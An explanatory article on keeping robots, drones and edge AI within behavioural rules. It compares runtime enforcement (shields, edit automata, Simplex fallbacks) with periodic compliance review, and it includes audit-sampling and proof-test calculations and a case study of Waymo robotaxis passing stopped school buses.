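# Runtime enforcement and periodic compliance review for robots, drones and edge AI

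## What are runtime enforcement and periodic compliance review?

Runtime enforcement and periodic compliance review are two ways of keeping a robot, a drone or a similar machine within the rules on its behaviour. Runtime enforcement uses a mechanism, usually on the machine itself, that checks each action before it takes effect and can block, change or replace it. In periodic compliance review, or periodic review for short, the operator's staff or an outside body inspect the machine, its records and the operator's procedures at intervals. The choice between them has become more pressing with edge AI, which runs on or near the machine it serves rather than in a distant data centre, because such a machine can choose and carry out an action before anyone has looked at it.

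Suppose a delivery drone carries parcels across a town and must stay inside a permitted area, while a robot arm lifts boxes in a warehouse and must not strike a worker. Both rules are behavioural constraints, which are rules on what a machine may do, such as a speed limit, a no-fly area or a ban on an action.

Neither rule is yet in a form that software can check. For the drone, somebody has to write the permitted area as coordinates and heights, which software can compare with the drone's estimated position. For the arm, a common solution is to set a minimum distance from the worker and stop the arm if the gap falls below it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring, and according to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 now covers it.

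### Four kinds of check

People can check a machine against its constraints before it enters service, at intervals afterwards, while it is working, or just before an action takes effect.

| Check | Who or what acts | Evidence | Speed | Can it still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Developer, customer or certifying body | Designs, proofs, simulations, trials | Weeks to years | Yes, for failures that the assessors foresaw |
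| Periodic review | Operator's staff or outside inspectors | Logs, maintenance records, procedures, the machine itself | Often days to months after an event | Not the harm already done, but perhaps the next |
| Runtime monitoring | Software, then whoever receives the alert | Live sensor readings and commands | Fast detection, slower human response | Only if somebody responds in time |
| Runtime enforcement | Software or hardware with control over the machine | Live sensor readings and the pending command | Before the command takes effect | Yes, if it detects the danger early enough and has a safe alternative |

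*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three parts of assessment before release that outsiders often confuse. Verification checks whether the system meets its requirements, validation checks whether it is the right system for its users, and certification determines whether it conforms to the standards for its class. The required level of safety can be very high. In commercial aviation, for example, developers must show that safety constraints hold for any failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours.

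Few developers of learned software can show anything of the kind. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. Autonomous systems are often too complex to verify completely, simulations rest on simplified models, and a system proved correct can still fail when the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Those assumptions help define the machine's operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which engineers designed the machine and its monitor. For example, successful drone trials in light wind provide little evidence of how the drone will behave in a gale.

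Periodic review can cover things that no sensor on the machine records. An inspector can find out whether staff replace worn batteries, or whether the permitted area in the drone's memory still matches the authorities' published map. But reviews happen only at intervals, so a drone that starts to stray the day after an inspection may keep straying until the next one.

Runtime monitoring means checking a machine's behaviour against its constraints while it operates, without being able to change that behaviour. Computer scientists call the formal version runtime verification. The same software can often be used for a later review. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) note in *ROSMonitoring in Action* that a monitor can check events as they occur or go through a recorded trace afterwards. Either way, it examines only what the machine did. According to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing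 for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), the method therefore gives precise information about real behaviour but limited coverage of what the machine might do.

Runtime enforcement is runtime monitoring that can also block, change or replace an action before it takes effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) states that it "additionally controls whether an operation is released."

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows how much depends on that power. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The cockpit warning system played an "altitude" alert just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet, then an alert to pull up at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery three times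 by radio. These warnings were correct but didn't help, because the only person who could act on them was unconscious. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been on these jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In that case the pilot was the primary controller. On a robot, the primary controller is the software that does the task. It is often learned, and nobody has proved it safe. In the Simplex architecture, a simpler, better verified backup controller takes over when the primary controller endangers a constraint. Other designs use a safety filter, which makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the machine within its constraints. Every design needs a fallback action for when enforcement intervenes. The drone might hover or land, and the arm might brake.

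Sarwar and colleagues simulate a car on cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The car starts 95 metres back, travelling at 10 metres per second, while the vehicle ahead holds a steady 13.9 metres per second. A faulty controller repeatedly commands more speed, and without enforcement the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. With enforcement, the software delays the first command to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches the 100 metres at which the safety model permits acceleration. When the gap shrinks below 100 metres again, at 5.22 seconds, the software inserts a command to hold speed that the controller had not sent. It discards another command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts one to slow down at 10.67 seconds.

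These interventions all happen while the car is still far outside the 10-metre limit. Enforcement has to keep the machine in its safe set, the states from which it can continue to meet its constraints. This set is smaller than the set of states in which the machine has not yet broken a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall that has not hit anything yet but, at 100 miles per hour, is moving too fast for any brakes to stop it in time.

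It also matters what the mechanism controls. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built an enforcement layer for ROS 2, a common software platform for robots, and tried it on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. Their constraint lets the base drive only when the arm is in a safe position, and blocks new arm movements while the base is driving. The layer can refuse a command before the robot accepts it, but must send an explicit cancellation afterwards. If the layer only suppresses the robot's progress reports, the software that ordered the movement can't see it, but the robot keeps moving.

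### Regimentation and sanctioning

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs or robots share an environment, call rules "norms" and distinguish between preventing violations and punishing them. Regimentation makes violating a norm impossible, as a ticket barrier does. Sanctioning leaves the violation possible and penalises it afterwards, as a ticket inspector does. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) compares sanctioning to a fine. Several of these researchers, including Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use "enforcement" to mean sanctioning, which is close to the opposite of runtime enforcement.

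Runtime enforcement is regimentation, or at least an attempt at it. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) describes the ideal mechanism as a guard, a function that takes the system's history and returns the next steps from which the system can still comply. A perfect guard would prevent every violation, allow all compliant behaviour and always leave the system a permitted next step. The paper shows that no such guard exists for some norms, even with unlimited computing power.

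Periodic review supports sanctioning by finding breaches after they happen and giving somebody grounds to fine the operator, suspend a permit or order repairs. These penalties fall on people and companies, so they improve a drone's behaviour only if those people can and do change the drone. Runtime monitoring alone neither prevents breaches nor punishes them, though it can supply evidence for a penalty. Assessment before release resembles regimentation of the whole machine because it keeps a robot arm that fails out of the warehouse, but the assessors have no control over the arm once it passes.

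The case for preventing violations is stronger for physical machines. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking a message between two programs leaves nothing physical to clean up, whereas a collision or a dropped object cannot be undone. In the paper's design for robots, the components that admit or refuse an action carry out regimentation, and a recovery component deals with violations that have already happened.

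Regimentation also has drawbacks. Grossi and colleagues report the common view that it makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. They also note that some norms cannot be regimented at all, such as the duty to return a library book within two weeks. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation ignores justified exceptions, such as a driver exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. The delivery drone could face the same problem if it could avoid a helicopter only by leaving its permitted area.

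The rule itself may also be wrong. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour, a €10,000 fine for speeding, and an aim that no car should spend more than 35 minutes there. A car driving at the limit needs 40 minutes, so the limit defeats the aim. If the authorities rely on sanctions, they can cut the fine to €5 so that more drivers break the limit, which benefits everyone. If a device in every car made speeding impossible, all the cars would be late until somebody changed the limit.

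Violations can therefore provide information about the rules. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that institutions should penalise some kinds of disobedience and also log them as a signal for reform. Perfect regimentation would remove that signal. The nearest replacement is an intervention log, which records when enforcement acted, on what data, and what followed. Hobbs and colleagues list recording data about each automatic recovery among the requirements for the F-16 system, and a reviewer can later use such records to check whether the limits are set correctly.

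One large drone maker has moved from regimentation towards sanctioning. In January 2025 DJI replaced the no-fly zones in its flight apps for US users with "enhanced warning zones". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that the app displays a warning but no longer stops users from flying in. DJI's *Get The Facts* appeals to the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. The company's policy chief also argued that Remote ID, which lets authorities identify a drone in flight, gives them the tools to enforce existing rules. Software that stops a flight is runtime enforcement by any ordinary definition, although DJI maintains that the old system was always educational and never an enforcement tool. Removing the block on flights leaves monitoring, with a possible penalty for the pilot afterwards. That may be reasonable when a pilot is watching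 the screen, but an autonomous delivery drone may have nobody there to read the warning.

### The case for runtime governance

Advocates often speak of runtime governance, a broader term that covers enforcement and the permissions, records and human overrides around it. Mavračić, who directs a firm called Symbiotic Dynamics, makes their case most bluntly in an opinion piece, *Governing AI that actually listens*. Mavračić writes that inventories, risk registers, checklists and after-the-fact reviews stop at the level of the organisation and "never reach the AI itself". An autonomous system's outputs change with each new input and with small drifts in its sensors, so conditions have changed by the time a reviewer finishes the checklist. One of the piece's examples is a medical device that decides at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin. A layer of rules on the device could hold back a risky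 dose and alert a clinician, which a quarterly audit cannot do.

The piece offers no measurements, and its insulin example doesn't fully support its call for "continuous compliance instead of periodic checks." The example is a good argument for a check at the moment of the dose, but someone still has to choose the dose limit and find out whether the glucose sensor remains accurate.

Qin and colleagues make a more careful case, with some evidence, for putting a robot's safety rules in a separate governance layer. They focus on robots that run on large AI models, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers of such robots often scatter safety rules through prompts and control code, where they are hard to inspect or change. A separate layer would let an operator test the rules in isolation and adapt them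 to a new site without changing the model.

In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during a task, it cut the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. Rival methods that only filter actions beforehand stopped unauthorised actions just as well, but could not detect problems once a task was under way. The continuous check therefore seems useful, although it did not prevent every unsafe continuation and the trials involved no physical robot.

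Safety engineers tend to like runtime enforcement but distrust large claims about it. In their tutorial on building such systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe two big advantages. A small safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than a complex controller, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification each time the controller is updated. Yet they call enforcement "not a panacea" and describe it as a way to raise confidence in safety, not a reason to neglect the safety of the primary controller. It adds cost and complexity, along with more parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. It can also produce nuisance activations, which are interventions when there was no danger. They advise leaving enforcement out if a simple controller would meet the requirements or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

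They also ask who checks the enforcement mechanism. Since lives may depend on it, it needs rigorous verification of its own, which is again a job for the people who do assessment before release. Its guarantees apply only to a mathematical model of the machine, and they no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from that model. If the brakes on the warehouse arm wear and its stopping distance grows, software that relies on the original distance will keep braking too late until somebody measures the brakes.

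## What does periodic review find, and what does it miss?

Periodic reviews typically find problems such as worn brakes on a robot arm. The reviewer usually starts with the risk assessment, in which the operator lists how the machine could hurt somebody and what prevents each kind of accident. For the warehouse arm, the operator might have written that workers approach only on foot and from the front, where a scanner detects them and stops the arm. The reviewer then visits the warehouse to check whether this is still true.

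The reviewer also reads the change records, because a machine that passed last year's inspection may be running different software now. A regulator may ask for years of these records. In its letter *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the robotaxi company Waymo to list every relevant design change since March 2020, with its date, the reason for it, the software versions before and after, and the vehicles that received it. NHTSA also asked about changes Waymo might make in the next 120 days.

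Next the reviewer samples the logs. For each incident, NHTSA requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, along with the software's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move. A reviewer can use this to tell whether the software misread the scene or read it correctly and chose the wrong action.

The reviewer tests protective functions because logs can't prove that they will work in the future. For the arm, the reviewer could place a test object in front of the scanner and time the stop. For the drone, the reviewer could set a temporary boundary across an empty field and watch whether the drone turns back. Staff interviews can reveal unrecorded practices, such as a night shift overriding the scanner to meet its targets. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the problems in earlier findings were solved, because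 a record that somebody installed a repair is weak evidence that it worked.

### How many runs should a reviewer sample?

Suppose the drone leaves its permitted area on one flight in 1,000, and a reviewer examines the logs of n flights picked at random. Each flight has a 0.999 chance of containing no violation, so the chance that none of the n flights contains one is 0.999^n. More generally, if a share p of runs contains a violation, the chance of finding at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

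A reviewer who samples 100 flights therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of finding a violation. The chance rises to about 63% with 1,000 flights and 95% with about 3,000. These figures assume the reviewer recognises every violation in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, the chance with 3,000 flights falls to about 78%.

By the same formula, if the drone strayed on 3% of its flights, a sample of 100 would still come back clean about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out violation rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100 clean flights are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

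Random sampling is also often the wrong way to choose runs for review, because many rules matter only in unusual situations that most runs never reach. If one flight in 100 passes close to the boundary and the drone crosses it on one in ten of those, the overall violation rate is still one in 1,000. But a reviewer who looks only at flights near the boundary needs about 29 of them, rather than 3,000 flights chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

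The formula also fails when the reviewer picks runs in batches. If every violation in a 90-day period happened on the day after a faulty update, a reviewer who pulls all the logs for one random day has a one in 90 chance of choosing the right day, however many flights took place that day. Reading the change records first would point the reviewer to the right day. The formula also does not apply if the operator chooses which logs to hand over.

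When machines all run the same software, a design fault in one is a fault in all of them, so it makes more sense to test one machine in many situations than to sample individual machines. If software can recognise a violation in a log, such as a drone's recorded position crossing a line on a map, it can search every flight and sampling is unnecessary. Sampling is most useful for violations that only a person can recognise.

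### How often should somebody test a protective function?

A protective function can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the delivery drone carries a parachute in case its motors fail. The drone may fly for years without needing it, so a jammed release will stay hidden until the next emergency or scheduled test. Engineers call such a test a proof test. They measure the danger as average unavailability, the chance that the function is not working when it is needed.

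If the release is equally likely to jam at any point between two tests, the fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. Average unavailability is therefore about λT/2, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures per hour and T is the number of hours between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. The parachute would fail in roughly one emergency in 230. The risk is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 0.0088 just before the next one.

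*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes the same formula from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. It assumes that repairs are quick compared with the interval between tests, and it restricts the formula to functions that have to act at most once a year and at most twice per test interval.

Many devices also test themselves. If the parachute's electronics check the release every few minutes and catch 90% of dangerous failures, only 0.0000001 dangerous failures per hour stay hidden, and average unavailability falls to about 0.00044. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces a fuller formula for a single channel (one with no duplicate to take over). It also counts detected failures, because the function stays out of order until somebody repairs it. If each repair takes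 eight hours and the drone keeps flying in the meantime, detected failures add only about 0.000007. Without self-tests, the operator would have to test the parachute about once a month to do as well.

This assumes that the yearly test finds everything the self-tests miss, which is optimistic. A technician may confirm that the release opens without checking whether the fabric has rotted. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, splits the formula into one term for failures that the test can reveal, which stay hidden for half a test interval on average, and another for the rest, which stay hidden for half the equipment's life. Suppose the parachute has no self-tests, lasts ten years, and has a yearly test that reveals 90% of its failures. Its average unavailability is then about 0.0083, almost twice the earlier figure, and just over half of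 that comes from the 10% of failures that the test can't reveal. Switching to monthly tests would only bring it down to about 0.0047, at which point improving the test would help more than running it more often.

The formula doesn't suit the scanner that protects workers from the warehouse arm, because it assumes that a fault could stay hidden for months. If workers approach the arm ten times a day, the next one would discover the fault within hours, possibly by being hit. Multiplying 0.0044 by the 3,650 approaches a year gives 16 failures to stop the arm each year, but a scanner with one dangerous failure per million hours breaks down only about once in 114 years.

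Engineers therefore rate such functions by dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces text from the standard's publisher, applies this measure to functions that have to act more than once a year or more than twice per test interval. For functions that work continuously, such as speed control on machinery, this failure rate is also the rate of dangerous events if nothing else intervenes. A yearly inspection hardly helps a single-channel function of this kind unless it catches wear before the part breaks. Protection has to come from reliable parts, a second channel, or self-tests fast enough to stop the machine before the next worker arrives.

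### What can only a review find?

These calculations cover parts that break, but not a function that works as designed and enforces the wrong rule. If someone enters the wrong coordinates for a drone's permitted area, the drone may stray on every flight while its monitor records no violations, because the monitor uses the same coordinates. The self-tests will also pass. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with a source outside the machine, such as the permit, the law or complaints from people living under the flight path.

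A disabled monitor can be just as hard to detect from the machine's own records. If a technician wires the arm's scanner to always signal "clear", the log will contain no interventions, which looks like a good safety record. A reviewer might notice that an arm that used to stop 40 times a month hasn't stopped since March. Walking up to the arm with a test object would show whether the scanner still works, and the staff can probably explain why somebody rewired it.

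Workplaces also change after the risk assessment. Suppose the warehouse opens a new aisle behind the arm and gives its workers electric carts. The scanner still covers only the front, and its stopping distance is still set for walking speed. Every component works, so no alarm sounds and component tests find no fault, but the scanner no longer protects everyone around the arm. Someone has to compare the assessment with the current warehouse to find the problem. The danger begins the day the aisle opens, so it makes more sense for the operator to reopen the assessment whenever the layout, task, software or workforce changes than to wait for a fixed yearly date.

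### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented recent example of outsiders finding a wrong rule involves Waymo's robotaxis. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side) extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle with no safety operator on board stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm.

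NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo, which was also looking into the problem, explained it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA in December 2025. The vehicles had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way were both reasonable rules, but the software wrongly gave priority to the second. A self-test for broken parts would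 not have found the defect, which Waymo estimated was present in all 3,067 systems covered by the report.

Waymo's first known case dates from 22 September, when its own field monitoring detected a vehicle that had slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case, and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

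Much of the outside evidence came from Austin, Texas. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. In a letter to Waymo of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a vehicle drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five show that the assurance was premature, but they don't prove that the fix failed, since some vehicles didn't receive it until 17 November.

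An ordinary log review could easily have missed these violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's vehicles safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If Austin's 1.5 violations a week were most of the national total, the rate was below one in 1,000 encounters, and a random sample of 100 encounters would probably have contained none. The district had a camera at every encounter with its own buses, so it didn't have to sample. It also didn't depend on Waymo's software to recognise a violation.

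The cameras couldn't show whether Waymo was worse than human drivers. School Transportation News puts illegal passes by all drivers in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, against 24 by Waymo vehicles from the start of the school year to mid-January. But Waymo accounts for a small share of the city's traffic. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief said he was confident that the company outperforms human drivers around school buses. To test that claim, a reviewer needs to know how often the vehicles meet a stopped bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle.

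The district had demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses carry students. A school police spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Such a short test in a parking lot was unlikely to reproduce every street layout, traffic pattern and human decision that might cause a violation.

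Better driving software might not have prevented one school bus violation in Austin on 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report on it from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. An empty Waymo vehicle correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Investigators could see the worker's mistake because they had video of the bus, whereas a log of the answer alone would have shown only that the vehicle had permission to proceed.

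*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026), from the local radio station Talk1370, reports a further violation on 25 March. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad. If any of those nine happened before the August release, the release can't have been the only cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. But most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then, and the investigation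 stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Outsiders can't work out the rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a vehicle receives a citation only if someone records and pursues the violation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents. If it finds the fix inadequate, it could demand a new or wider recall.

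## Which rules can a machine enforce while it is running?

To stop Waymo's vehicles from passing school buses, an enforcement layer would have needed to contain the right rule, recognise the bus and brake in time. Better sensors and software would help with that rule, but some other rules have a form that no enforcement layer can enforce, however good its sensors.

### What can a monitor enforce by stopping a program?

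*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave the basic answer for computer security by considering a monitor that follows a program step by step and shuts the program down if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating system protections work this way. The monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

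Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet. Whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone. Later events must not be able to repair a breach, because the program might end before they happen. And every breach must show up after a finite number of steps, because otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could act.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. "The drone never leaves its permitted area" is one, because the record of the flight up to the crossing proves the breach. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as "the drone eventually delivers the parcel". No finite record proves a breach of this rule, because the drone may still deliver later, and stopping the drone would guarantee that it never does.

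The terms "safety" and "liveness" don't match everyday usage. "The drone never plays music" is a safety property, and "the arm eventually releases a trapped worker" is a liveness property.

### What do suppression and delay add?

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, called an edit automaton, which can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one that the program didn't request. It can therefore simulate a series of actions while holding them back, then release them all once the series complies. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a bank transfer happens completely or not at all.

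Like the ideal guard that Alechina and colleagues describe, the monitor has to prevent every violation (soundness) and leave compliant behaviour unchanged (transparency). An edit automaton can do this for every reasonable safety property and for some liveness properties. One such liveness property is that a program that takes any action must eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this, because the program is in breach from its first action until the audit. An edit automaton holds back every action until the program attempts the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, which also complies with the rule.

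The method works when a compliant run repeatedly reaches points where everything it has done so far complies with the rule. It fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens, because a program could always open the next file before closing the current one. Such a program closes every file eventually, but at least one is always open after the first is opened, so the monitor would never release anything.

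*Enforcement Monitoring wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier) gives a systematic way to build monitors with a memory. The method covers safety properties, guarantee properties (something must happen at least once) and response properties (something must keep happening).

In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2011), Falcone and the same two colleagues discuss rules whose outcome is still open. Suppose a drone must either stay below 60 metres throughout or eventually report that it climbed higher. If it climbs to 70 metres and hasn't yet reported, a conventional monitor returns "don't know", the same verdict it gives a drone that has stayed low. The researchers prefer a provisional verdict on whether the machine has complied so far. This suits periodic review, because the verdict becomes final when the flight ends.

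Most of the extra power of edit automata comes from holding actions back, and Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible. A monitor can't hold back an email if the program needs the reply to continue. It also can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, which is true of most of a robot's movements.

### What changes when the machine is physical?

The first difference is that a monitor can't stop time. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since the record shows when the wait becomes too long, but the seconds keep passing even if the monitor stops the program. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it.

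Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, generalise this by separating events that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The mechanism can enforce this by observing the failure, counting ticks and blocking logins.
- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time. The mechanism can't enforce this, because a tick completes the breach and it can't block a tick.

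If the mechanism refused every request, it would be sound but not transparent, because it would block requests that the system would have met in time.

A worker's movements are also events that the robot arm can only observe. The arm can't enforce "the arm and the worker never touch", because the worker could walk into it while it is standing still. The enforcement layer controls the arm's commands, so it can enforce "send no movement command while the scanner reports somebody within two metres". Whether that rule prevents injuries depends on whether two metres is far enough and how reliably the scanner detects people.

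The second difference is that motors need a new command every few milliseconds, and a drone that doesn't get one keeps moving, so an enforcer has to decide quickly. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, add a second enforcer that handles only late commands. If no command has arrived just before a deadline, a short piece of verified code commands the drone to hover. They demonstrated this on only one small Parrot drone in a laboratory, with a person steering it by game controller and six cameras tracking its position. The software that checked each command sometimes caused the delay itself, and the hover command then kept the drone inside its virtual fence.

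Physical machines also lack an action that is always safe. Schneider's monitors are easy to combine because halting a program never violates a safety property that the program has obeyed so far. Hovering keeps a drone inside its permitted area but drains its battery, while landing saves the battery but might put the drone on a road. So a drone may be able to obey each of two rules separately but not both together.

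### How can software build an enforcer from a rule?

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) describe a way to automatically generate an enforcer, which they call a shield. They designed it for electronic hardware that must produce an output at every step. The shield can only replace a wrong output immediately, because it can't halt the system, delay it or wait to see what happens next.

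The paper's example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. The full controller also handles traffic flow, pedestrian buttons and the weather, so it may be too complicated to verify, but the shield needs only these three rules.

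Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next". Software turns the rules into an automaton with three normal states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state. It then treats enforcement as a game in which, at each turn, the environment sets the inputs and the shield sets the output. The shield loses if the automaton ever reaches the error state. Standard methods find the states from which the shield can always avoid losing, and a winning move for each. If the starting state isn't among them, no shield can enforce the rules.

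A shield that always kept both roads on red would satisfy all three rules, but traffic would never move. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require it to change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield could keep the farm road on green or switch both to red, but it cannot determine which the controller should have chosen. It corrects the output, keeps track of both possibilities, and uses the controller's later outputs to narrow them down. After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most a set number of steps. If the controller makes another error during that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer minimises its changes.

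*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) gives engineers more control over this trade-off by letting them set a hard limit on how far the shield may deviate. The software then tries to minimise the total deviation within that limit.

Such a shield works with any controller, including one bought from a supplier who keeps the code secret. But the method of Bloem and colleagues assumes that each input and output is either true or false, so for a drone, engineers must either divide the map into cells or use methods that calculate the safe set for continuous movement.

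### How do four ordinary rules become checks?

All of these methods need the rule as a predicate, a statement that software can evaluate as true or false at every control cycle.

| Rule | Possible check | What the machine must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the permitted area | The drone's position lies inside the mapped area, with enough margin to stop | Position, speed and the likely error in both |
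| Keep contact force under a limit | Measured force ≤ limit | Force wherever the arm could touch somebody |
| Keep enough battery to return | Remaining energy ≥ energy needed to get home + reserve | Charge, route length, wind and load |
| Do not film people at home | If a person at home is in view, the camera is not recording | Whether there is a person in view, whether that person is at home, and where the images go |

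The easiest rule to enforce is that a drone must stay inside a permitted area. De Niza and colleagues represent the area as a rectangle and the drone's state as its position and heading. If the drone gets too close to one side, the enforcer replaces its heading with one that points back inside.

A limit on contact force is harder to enforce because a sensor measures the force only after contact. A sensor in a robot arm's wrist may also miss a collision at the elbow. Qin and colleagues point out that governing a robot requires live data on both contact forces and how close people are. A practical enforcer would limit the arm's speed near people, so that any contact is likely to be gentle, and stop the arm if the measured force starts to rise.

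The battery rule replaces a liveness property, that the drone eventually gets home, with a safety property, that it always has enough energy to do so. A monitor can't guarantee the first, but it can check the second at every moment. The check depends heavily on the wind estimate. Suppose the drone is 3 kilometres from home, flies at 15 metres per second and uses 500 watts. The return takes 200 seconds and about 28 watt-hours in still air, but 300 seconds and about 42 watt-hours against a headwind of 5 metres per second. If the check is based on still air, the drone could pass it all the way out and then run out of power on the way back.

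The rule against filming people at home is hard to enforce because most of its terms are hard to detect or define. Software can detect many people in images, though it may miss someone behind a window. But no sensor measures whether a person is "at home". A garden or a balcony probably counts, but a shared driveway might not, and the customer waiting for the parcel may have agreed to appear on camera. "Film" is also unclear, because the drone may need its camera to land. Schneider describes a similar problem with a rule against sending messages. A program may have many ways to send one, so the rule's definition has to include them all. Enforcing the filming rule would likewise require finding every place where the drone's images end up, including crash logs and the video feed to a remote pilot.

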